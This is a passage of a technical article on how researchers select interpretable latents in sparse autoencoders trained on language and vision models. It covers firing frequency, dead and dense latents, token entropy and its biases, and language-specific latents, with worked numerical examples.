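# Selecting interpretable latents in sparse autoencoders and testing whether they are stable

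## What a latent is and why latents have to be selected

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to help them interpret a larger one, usually a language model. The larger network turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each pattern belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Some latents are active when a text is about the Byzantine Empire, some when a word starts with the letters "Tor", and some are never active, so anyone who wants to use an SAE has to select which latents to work with.

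### Tokens, activations and superposition

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is split into subword tokens, so that "Torquay" may become "Tor" and "quay". At every layer, the model then computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). This vector has 2,048 numbers in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 4,096 in the 8-billion version, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which documents a public release of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Qwen models. Many SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. By the middle of the model, the vector for "Tor" also contains information from the preceding words, which earlier layers have mixed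 in.

Interpreting such vectors one neuron at a time, by finding the texts that make each neuron's value large, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

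In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen. They trained tiny networks to pass five input properties of unequal importance through only two dimensions. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each property absent from 80 per cent of inputs), it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so the presence of one property looks like a faint presence of others, but this does little harm when properties are rare because they seldom occur together. Larger spaces have far more room because, although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number that can be almost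 perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. In a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one input only, the network predicts the next token with certainty for that input and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the inputs, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. An SAE needs only the weaker assumption that a sum of a few directions approximates each activation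 well.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Write h for the activation of one token, a vector of d numbers. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has one row for each latent. The SAE scores each latent by taking the dot product of its row with h and adding a bias. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z, the list of latent activations. The second line is the decoder. W_dec has one column for each latent, called its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ in proportion to its activation. The encoder row determines when a latent is active and the decoder direction determines what it contributes, but training does not force the two to be the same.

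The dictionary size, F, is the number of latents, normally several times d. The number of active latents is the count of non-zero entries in z, often written as L0. Many papers call latents "features". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latent" because it distinguishes the directions an SAE has learned from the concepts the language model is supposed to contain, and users want to find out whether the two coincide.

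Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction, and L_reg penalises activity. A larger α gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. People who train SAEs usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower an activity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

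SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and L_reg is the sum of the activations. Because the penalty falls on size as well as on number, active latents come out weaker than they should, a bias known as shrinkage.
- **TopK.** The SAE keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied this older idea to GPT-4.
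- **BatchTopK.** For a batch of B tokens the SAE keeps the B × k largest scores overall, and one token may have more active latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, so that the result for one token does not depend on its neighbours in the batch.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero. The penalty typically counts active latents directly.

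To judge the reconstruction, researchers report explained variance:

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all tokens. An SAE that always returned this average would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1.

### A dictionary of three latents

In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, three latents have the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the biases are zero, and the activation function is TopK with k = 1.

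| Token | h | Scores of latents 1, 2, 3 | z | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "peaceful" | (2.4, 0) | 2.4, 0, −1.92 | 2.4, 0, 0 | (2.4, 0) |
| "calm" | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0, 0.5, −1.9 | 2.0, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0) |
| "longer" in "no longer" | (0.3, 1.8) | 0.3, 1.8, −1.32 | 0, 1.8, 0 | (0, 1.8) |
| "Tor" in "Torquay" | (−1.6, −1.2) | −1.6, −1.2, 2.0 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| "Tor" in "Torvalds" | (−1.2, −0.9) | −1.2, −0.9, 1.5 | 0, 0, 1.5 | (−1.2, −0.9) |

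The SAE rebuilds three of the five vectors exactly. It loses the 0.5 in "calm" and the 0.3 in "longer", but still explains about 98 per cent of the variance over the five tokens. Three latents fit into two dimensions because only one of them has to be active at a time.

To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the tokens on which it is most active and look for what they share. Latent 1 is most active on "peaceful" and "calm", so a first label might be "words for calm". Latent 3 is active on "Tor" whatever the rest of the word is. The procedure is the same for real dictionaries, but the lists are longer. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) shows the top examples for a latent labeled "Byzantine Empire". They include English, French and Spanish sentences about the Eastern Roman Empire, so the latent is not just detecting one English word.

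A list of a latent's strongest examples can miss weaker activations on unrelated words. In the toy example, under plain ReLU, latent 1 would also have an activation of 0.3 on "longer", which has nothing to do with calm.

Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how alike two latents are. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so for decoder directions of length one it equals the dot product. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In the table, the cosine similarity is 0 between latents 1 and 2 and −0.8 between latents 1 and 3. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.1, so a value of 0.7 between two latents is strong evidence that they are related.

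### Why nobody can look at them all

Public dictionaries are very large. *Qwen-Scope* offers between 32,000 and 128,000 latents per layer, with 50 or 100 of them active on a token. The 28 layers of the smallest of its seven models have roughly 900,000 latents in total at one sparsity setting. The dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues range from 16,000 to a million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

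Some of these latents are dead, meaning that they activate on no token in a long sample. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million tokens. Up to 90 per cent of their latents died without countermeasures. Countermeasures reduced this to 7 per cent, even in the largest SAE. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive.

These numbers are from 2024, and the cause of dead latents is now clearer. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on several models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. A latent's score is the sum of a constant part, from the average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If the average is large compared with the variation,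 a latent whose encoder row points away from the average starts with a negative score on every input. It then receives no gradient, so training cannot change it. Subtracting the average beforehand cut the share of latents dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98 per cent to under 5. For every language model they tested, they could train an SAE with no dead latents, so careful training can mostly prevent the problem in language models, and a simple count of activations identifies any dead latents that remain.

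Redundant latents are harder to filter out. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total and warned that many probably overlap. Within one dictionary, near-copies can be identified by their high cosine similarity and by being active together.

The biggest problem is latents that are alive and distinct but have no clear meaning. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that most of the 1,024 latents in its dictionary matched no concept that the researchers tested. It also warns that some apparent matches will be coincidences. Testing 1,024 meaningless latents against a single property at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 50 matches by chance.

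A judge, human or machine, must therefore check latents one by one, which costs money. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of another protein-structure model, tested 141 sampled latents with a median of 42 trials each, in which the judge had to spot the one example that did not belong. Only 61 of the latents beat chance on a lenient statistical test. At the same rate, a dictionary of 32,000 latents would need more than 1.3 million trials. Gao and colleagues note that a description can be too broad and still score well, such as "stop" for a latent that is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Exposing the error means checking many texts where the label applies but the latent is inactive, which they found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. Computing how often a latent is active, or how widely its activity spreads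 over the vocabulary (its token entropy), is cheap by comparison, so such statistics are attractive as a first filter.

Peng and colleagues note that for a concept known in advance, a simple classifier trained on the model's own activations generally does as well as an SAE or better. They see the advantage of SAEs in finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify. In that case, the user has no list of wanted concepts to check the dictionary against, and still has to select latents.

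### Pattern, recurrence and effect

A latent can be good in three ways: someone can state the pattern on which it is active, it recurs when someone retrains the SAE, and it affects the model's output. The training loss guarantees none of these, since it depends only on how accurately the SAE reconstructs h and how few latents it uses to do so.

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines these weights and the other random choices. Ideally, two runs that differ only in the seed would learn the same latents in a different order. To check whether a latent recurs, researchers look for one in the other run whose decoder direction has high cosine similarity to its own. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the latents recur.

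A clear pattern does not show that a latent is one of those. Gerasimov and colleagues list a latent for "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" whose description predicted its activity well, but the latent reappeared in almost none of their other runs. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who obtained plausible descriptions from SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A good description is evidence about when the latent is active, but only weak evidence that the model itself is organised around that unit.

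Researchers test a latent's effect by switching it off or turning it up and observing how the output changes. Ordinary SAE training ignores these downstream effects, so Bricken and colleagues could use them afterwards as an independent check on their interpretations. Barez and colleagues divide the check into necessity (removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses), sufficiency (activating it alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the effect matches the concept and does not bring in others). A large effect alone does not establish any of the three, or that the latent recurs across seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that selecting latents because switching them off has a large effect often yields ones that depend on the seed. Many of those latents reconstruct a single dominant component of the activations, which is so large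 that removing any part of it disturbs the model.

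## Counting when and on which tokens a latent fires

The statistics about a latent that take the least compute come from one pass over text kept out of the SAE's training. At every token, a researcher records the token's vocabulary entry and how active each latent is. Counts from these records show how often a latent is active (or "fires"), how strongly, and on which tokens.

### Frequency and strength

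For a sample of N tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues define two numbers for each latent i:

ω_i = (number of tokens with z_i > 0) / N

μ_i = (sum of z_i over the sample) / (number of tokens with z_i > 0)

A latent's activation frequency, ω, is the share of tokens on which it is active, and μ is its mean activation on those tokens. Suppose a latent fires 100 times in a million tokens, ten times at strength 10 and ninety times at strength 0.1. Its frequency is 0.01 per cent. Its mean activation is 109/100, or 1.09, although it never fires near that strength.

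In a TopK SAE, N tokens allow at most N × k firings, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes, so the average firing frequency over F latents cannot exceed k/F. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports an average that matches this limit, 32/4,096 or about 0.78 per cent. Since this average is determined by k and F, the spread of frequencies around it is more informative. When some latents never fire, others can fire more often.

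Definitions of "active" vary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* counts only activations above the median of all positive activations in the dictionary. For the latent just described, any threshold between 0.1 and 10 would cut the frequency tenfold. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that firing density on a single text depends on the text as well as the latent. A latent for Byzantine history fires often in an article on Constantinople and not at all in a recipe. Two frequencies are comparable only if they were measured with the same threshold on the same corpus.

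### Latents too rare to measure

Dead latents are discarded first, but a latent that doesn't fire in the sample may only be rare. If firings were independent, seeing none in a million tokens would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the latent's frequency is below about three in a million. Studies also define "dead" differently. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, call a latent dead after five training batches without a firing, and 43 per cent of the latents in their TopK SAE with k = 32 met that definition. The text-to-speech SAE, also with k = 32, had no dead latents after a million tokens. The two SAEs differ in size, training and definition of "dead", so we can conclude little from these figures about which is better.

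Latents that fire a few times are harder to deal with. A count of 100 independent firings has a standard error of about 10 per cent, and a count of four has one of 50 per cent. Real firings cluster in documents, which makes the true error larger. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore set a floor of 100 firings in 1.31 million held-out tokens. They wanted to predict which latents recur across seeds, and without a floor their classifier could have scored well just by spotting dead latents. Their SAEs had 8,192 latents each and read a small language model, Pythia-70m. The effect of the floor depended heavily on k:

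| k | Never fired | Fired fewer than 100 times | Reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 9.2% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 9.3% | 21.4% |

At k = 256, removing only the dead latents would leave a set in which three in ten were still too rare to measure.

The right floor depends on the dictionary and the sample size, so 100 will not suit every case. With k = 64, the average latent in this dictionary fires about 10,000 times in the sample, which is 100 times the floor. In a dictionary of 128,000 latents with 50 active per token, the average latent would fire only about 500 times in the same sample, and the floor would remove many latents just because the sample was short. Raising that average to 100 times the floor would take about 26 million tokens.

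Other studies require far fewer activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drops latents with fewer than 10 activations in its test set, and *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026), which uses SAE latents to index documents for search, drops those with fewer than 5 occurrences in 10,000 documents. Five occurrences are far too few to estimate how a latent's activity is distributed over a vocabulary, though they may be enough to look up an example.

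A latent below the floor has fired too few times to be judged. It may represent a concept that is rare in the sample, so someone who cares about rare concepts should collect more text, or text on the right subject, before discarding it. The floor also can't replace a stability test. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, but a latent active on 0.18 per cent of tokens would still fire more than 2,000 times in a sample of 1.31 million, which is above the floor.

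### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Dense latents are at the other end, and researchers usually define them as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Their strongest examples often have nothing obvious in common, and there is some statistical support for distrusting them. When McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a written description of each latent and asked it to pick out the texts on which the latent was active, it did slightly worse on latents that fired more often.

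Part of the explanation lies in the training penalty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, observe that a penalty on the number of active latents amounts to a penalty on the sum of all the frequencies. One latent active on half of all tokens costs as much as 500 latents that are each active on 0.1 per cent. Nothing in the penalty discourages the dense one if it helps the reconstruction. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

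penalty ∝ Σ ω_i (1 + ω_i/ω₀)

With ω₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 3 for the dense latent and about 0.5 for the 500 rare ones combined. The new penalty removed most dense latents from an SAE with 131,000 latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version when training SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, and it eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens, as measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Those SAEs lack dense latents because of how the team trained them, so the absence is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks signals that are active most of the time.

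Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents was right. These latents might represent something nobody had yet interpreted, and the penalty might just split one uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often and are equally uninterpretable.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are by-products of SAE training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that component from every activation. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and the result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents either; their number settled early and then stayed flat. The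 cause therefore lies in the model's activations, but it is still unclear whether each dense latent has a meaning of its own.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line, and a description of only one of them covers half of the quantity's range. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. The product approaches 1 when both similarities approach −1. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9.

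The researchers then sorted the dense latents of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using a rough automatic test for each:

| Class | What the latent tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance beyond ±0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | When steering changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change is in the intended direction more than 75% of the time |
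| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's weight in the ten directions to which the output layer responds least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
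| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

There is good reason for several of these signals to be dense. For example, a model that has to predict full stops needs to track its place in the sentence at every token. Alphabet latents made up 20 per cent of the dense latents in layer 25 (21 latents), and nullspace latents made up another 40 per cent. Some of the nullspace latents affect how confident the model is. Removing the direction of one of them made the model's next-token probabilities markedly more concentrated.

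These percentages imply that the layer has roughly a hundred dense latents, well under 1 per cent of a dictionary of 16,384. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on an average token at least ten of them are active. Filtering them out barely shortens the list of latents but removes much of what the SAE uses to rebuild each activation.

An ordinary interpretation test can fail on a latent that does something specific, as with the context-binding latents. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along each direction while it continued a text, then asked a second language model which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the answer was "unclear" in 2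 to 5 per cent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Standard interpretation pools examples from many texts, so it would probably find no meaning in these latents. The researchers could not rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

The study's title overstates its results. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and the principal-component class has a geometric description but no obvious meaning. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. They also warn that the SAE may have found the right subspace but divided it along the wrong axes. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports this second concern, since it found that the subspace of the dense latents recurred across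 seeds but the individual latents did not.

Allowing too many or too few active latents per token can also distort firing frequencies. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares SAEs on Gemma 2 2B that allow between 10 and 2,000. At 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed several concepts, which the paper interprets as a sign that some were firing too often and others too rarely. One way to check a dense latent is to change this number and see whether the latent still appears, as the principal-component latents of Sun and colleagues did.

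The 10 per cent threshold means different things in different dictionaries. In the SAE of Lim and colleagues with k = 256, only 31 per cent of the latents were alive. If 256 latents fired on every token, the average live latent fired on about 10 per cent of tokens, so "dense" would describe a typical latent there. A more defensible filter puts dense latents in a separate group, merges opposite pairs, and checks them for position, word class and effects on the output. A researcher can then ignore most of this group when looking only for topic latents, but not when explaining the model's predictions.

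Frequency should also affect how people grade a whole dictionary. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of words, while a much smaller number of uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. A random sample of its latents would look very interpretable, but weighting each latent's interpretation score by how often it fires would reveal the problem.

### Two ways to compute token entropy

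Two latents with the same frequency can behave very differently, one firing only on "the" and the other on hundreds of different words. Token entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v)

The sum is over the tokens v in the vocabulary, and π(v) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on v. Researchers compute this share in two ways.

- **Count form.** Gerasimov and colleagues divide the number of firings on v by the total number of firings. Weak and strong firings count equally.
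- **Weighted form.** Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, add up the activation on v and divide by the total activation. They include only the latent's strongest examples, the same ones from which a language model writes its description.

A latent that fires on a single token has entropy H = 0. One that fires equally on K tokens has H = ln K, so exp(H) = K. In general, exp(H) is the number of equally used tokens that would produce the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula to measure a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species.

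The latent from the beginning of this section shows how far apart the two forms can be. Let its ten firings at strength 10 all fall on one token, and let its ninety firings at strength 0.1 fall on ninety other tokens, once each. By counts, the main token has a share of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.01:

H = −0.1 ln 0.1 − 90 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.23 + 4.14 = 4.37

That is about 79 effective tokens. When tokens are weighted by summed activation, the main token has 100/109 of the total and each of the others has 0.1/109, so the entropy is about 0.66, or about 2 effective tokens. Using only the ten strongest firings would give an entropy of exactly 0.

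The difference can also go the other way. The second latent in the table below fires most often on commas, but nearly all of its activation falls on ten other words.

| Latent | Count form: H and exp(H) | Weighted form: H and exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firings at 10 on one token, one at 0.1 on each of 90 others | 4.37, about 79 | 0.66, about 2 |
| Ninety firings at 0.1 on the comma, one at 10 on each of 10 words | 0.56, about 2 | 2.40, about 11 |
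| Equal firings on 50 words that begin with "wr" | 3.91, exactly 50 | 3.91, exactly 50 |
| Equal firings on 50 words about grief | 3.91, exactly 50 | 3.91, exactly 50 |

The weighted form is closer to what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The count form is more relevant to someone who plans to use the latent as a detector and treat any activation as a hit, because 90 per cent of the first latent's hits would come from tokens other than its main one. A large gap between the two forms is a reason to look at the weak activations separately.

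### Why entropy does not measure meaning

The last two rows of the table are identical because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares. Replacing every word in a latent's list with a different word leaves H unchanged, so fifty unrelated words would also give ln 50. High entropy can come from an abstract concept, a spelling pattern or a mix of unrelated words. Heap and colleagues say that it is not a direct measure of abstractness.

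In the researchers' own results on Pythia-6.9b, some latents had high entropy because they were active on many different tokens, yet their descriptions predicted their activity well. As a control, the researchers fed the model a fresh random vector for each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. The latents from this control also had high entropy, but their descriptions predicted their activity poorly.

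A simpler measure has the same limitation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens and calls the latent highly token-dependent if the share exceeds half. By that rule, between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked latents were token-dependent, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The "wr" latent would also count as token-dependent, as would the grief latent in the table, since 30 of its 50 words carry 60 per cent of its activation.

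Low entropy is easier to interpret because it means that the latent's activity is concentrated on a few tokens, though those tokens alone may not determine when it fires. The latent that Gao and colleagues found at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" has an entropy near 0, just like a latent that fires on every "stop". The two can be told apart by calculating the share of all occurrences of "stop" in the sample on which the latent is active. A share near 1 suggests that the latent simply detects the word, while a much lower share means that the surrounding text matters, so the latent may be worth keeping even for someone who has no use for word detectors.

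### Small samples, tokenizers and frequency bands

Entropy estimates are too low when firings are few. A latent with 20 firings can have touched at most 20 different tokens, so its measured entropy cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.00, however broad the latent really is. The usual shortfall is worse than this ceiling suggests, because some tokens come up twice by chance. For a latent that truly fires equally on 50 tokens, the expected results are:

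| Firings in the sample | Highest possible H | Expected H | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 16 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.89 | 49 |

The true value is 3.91. For larger samples, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/2n, where K is the number of tokens on which the latent can fire and n is the number of firings. A minimum of 100 firings is therefore reasonable for estimating mean activation but rather low for estimating the entropy of a broad latent. These figures assume that firings are independent. Twenty firings from one obituary contain less information than 20 firings from 20 documents.

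The tokenizer also affects the entropy. Many vocabularies have separate entries for "grief", "Grief" and the same words with a leading space. A latent that fires equally often on all four forms has H = ln 4, or four effective tokens, even though it responds to only one word. Merging these variants before counting corrects this. Word fragments are harder to correct for. If a tokenizer has whole entries for "wrist", "wreck" and the other "wr" words, the latent in the example has an entropy of 3.91. If the tokenizer splits each word after "wr" and the latent fires on that fragment, the entropy is 0, although the latent responds to the same words. Comparing entropies between models with different tokenizers can therefore be misleading.

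These shares depend on the corpus. For the same model and layer, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that activation was generally less concentrated on a few tokens with s1K, a set of difficult problems with worked reasoning, than with answers to general questions. A cutoff chosen on one kind of text will therefore not select the same latents on another.

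A single entropy cutoff for a whole dictionary also selects partly on frequency. Suppose one latent fires 20 times on 20 different words about grief, and another fires 5,000 times, spread evenly over 30 tokens. Their entropies are 3.00 and 3.40. A cutoff of 3.2 would label the grief latent narrow, even though it never fired on the same word twice. By contrast, a latent active on 30 per cent of tokens cannot have a very low entropy. Even the most common English tokens, such as "the" and the comma, each make up only around a twentieth of ordinary text, so the latent must fire on quite a few different ones.

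The remedy is to compare latents on similar numbers of firings. A researcher can sort latents into bands, for instance 100 to 300 firings, 300 to 1,000 and so on, and take the lowest or highest tenth by entropy within each. A researcher can also draw the same number of firings at random from every latent, compute H on the draw, and average over several draws. This gives H the same maximum for every latent, although sampling still lowers H more for broad latents than for narrow ones.

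Latents in the same frequency band still differ in ways that can guide selection. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well a general-purpose text embedding predicts which latents are active in a text, and found that predictability varied widely within every band. Lim and colleagues split latents into tenths by frequency to check their predictor of recurrence, and it worked about equally well in each tenth. If it had worked only across the whole dictionary, it might have been no more than a way of counting firings that takes more compute.

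## Entropy over image labels, languages and layers

Besides tokens, researchers have computed the entropy of a latent's activity over image classes, languages, model layers and positions in a training batch. The same latent can have high entropy over one set of categories and low entropy over another. For example, a latent that fires on every Hindi word and almost nothing else has high entropy over tokens, because Hindi has many words, but close to zero entropy over languages.

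| Categories | What is counted | What low entropy means | What researchers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | Activation on images of each class | The latent's strongest images share a class | Everything; the score guides browsing |
| Languages | Share of each language's tokens on which the latent fires | It fires mostly in one language | Latents that are dense in one language and much rarer in the others |
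| Layers | Activation at each layer | It works at one layer | Everything; the score describes the dictionary |
| Positions in a training batch | Encoder score at each position | A few positions account for its activity | A pool of the highest-scoring latents, which may then become active |

### Image labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and any of PatchSAE's 49,152 latents can be active on any patch. For each latent, the researchers collected the ImageNet images (photographs sorted into 1,000 classes) on which it was most active. They summed the latent's activation for each class, divided each sum by the total and computed the entropy of the resulting shares. They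 credit this measure to a post from earlier that year.

A label entropy of zero means that the latent's strongest images all belong to one class. High entropy is ambiguous, as it is with tokens. It can come from a latent for dogs, which fires on many breeds, each with its own label, or from a latent for the colour blue, which fires on many unrelated objects. To separate the two cases, the researchers also computed the standard deviation of the label numbers, since related classes tend to have neighbouring numbers. ImageNet's 118 dog breeds are numbered consecutively, so a latent spread evenly over them has a standard deviation of about 34, compared with about 289 for a latent spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

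This works better for animals than for objects. The usual numbering lists most manufactured objects alphabetically, which puts "acoustic guitar" 144 places from "electric guitar". A latent active equally on both has a standard deviation of 72, twice that of the dog latent, although its concept is narrower. Distance in a taxonomy would be a safer measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that the hierarchy among its latents aligns well with expert taxonomies such as the one used by iNaturalist, a database of species.

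Lim, Choi and colleagues used these numbers to explore the dictionary and set no cutoff. Many latents with rare, weak activations and high label entropy had no recognisable meaning. Among latents that activated often and strongly, those with low entropy usually corresponded to a specific class and those with high entropy to a shared visual style. Discarding every latent with high label entropy would therefore remove the style latents as well as the meaningless ones.

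Later vision studies also compare latents with image classes, but not always through entropy. *SALVE* (2025) finds class-specific latents from their average activation on each class. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's firings that fall on the class with the share of the class's images on which it fires. The choice of measure affects which latents are selected, because low entropy shows that a latent is exclusive to a class but not that it detects the class reliably. For example, a latent that fires on 5 of 100 photographs of a tench, and on nothing else, has a label entropy of zero but an F1 score of only about 0.10.

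### Languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for latents that belong to one language. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts an earlier measure for neurons called language activation probability entropy. They ran it on text in 15 languages, with roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens for each:

1. For each language, compute the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
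2. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the result.
3. Keep the latent only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples.
4. Assign it to every language where its share of tokens is at least half of its highest share, and call it language-specific if only one language qualifies.

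Suppose that there are three languages and a latent is active on 18 per cent of tokens in the first and 1 per cent in each of the others. The shares 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after division by their sum:

H = −0.90 ln 0.90 − 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.39

The maximum entropy for three languages is ln 3, about 1.10. The latent passes the 10 per cent condition, and its shares for the other two languages are both below half of 0.18, so it counts as specific to the first language if it is also active in 98 per cent of that language's examples. A latent with shares of 0.0018, 0.0001 and 0.0001 has the same entropy but fails the frequency conditions.

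The researchers chose those conditions because the earlier method's threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, was unsuitable for SAE latents. It was about 0.5 for the neurons of one large model, but only 0.0007 for the much sparser SAE latents, so it would have excluded almost nothing. The new conditions are meant to keep dense latents, which a density filter would discard if run on text in the latents' own languages. On an equal mixture of 15 languages, a latent active on 18 per cent of tokens in one language and 1 per cent in each of the others would be active on only about 2 per cent of tokens overall and would pass the filter.

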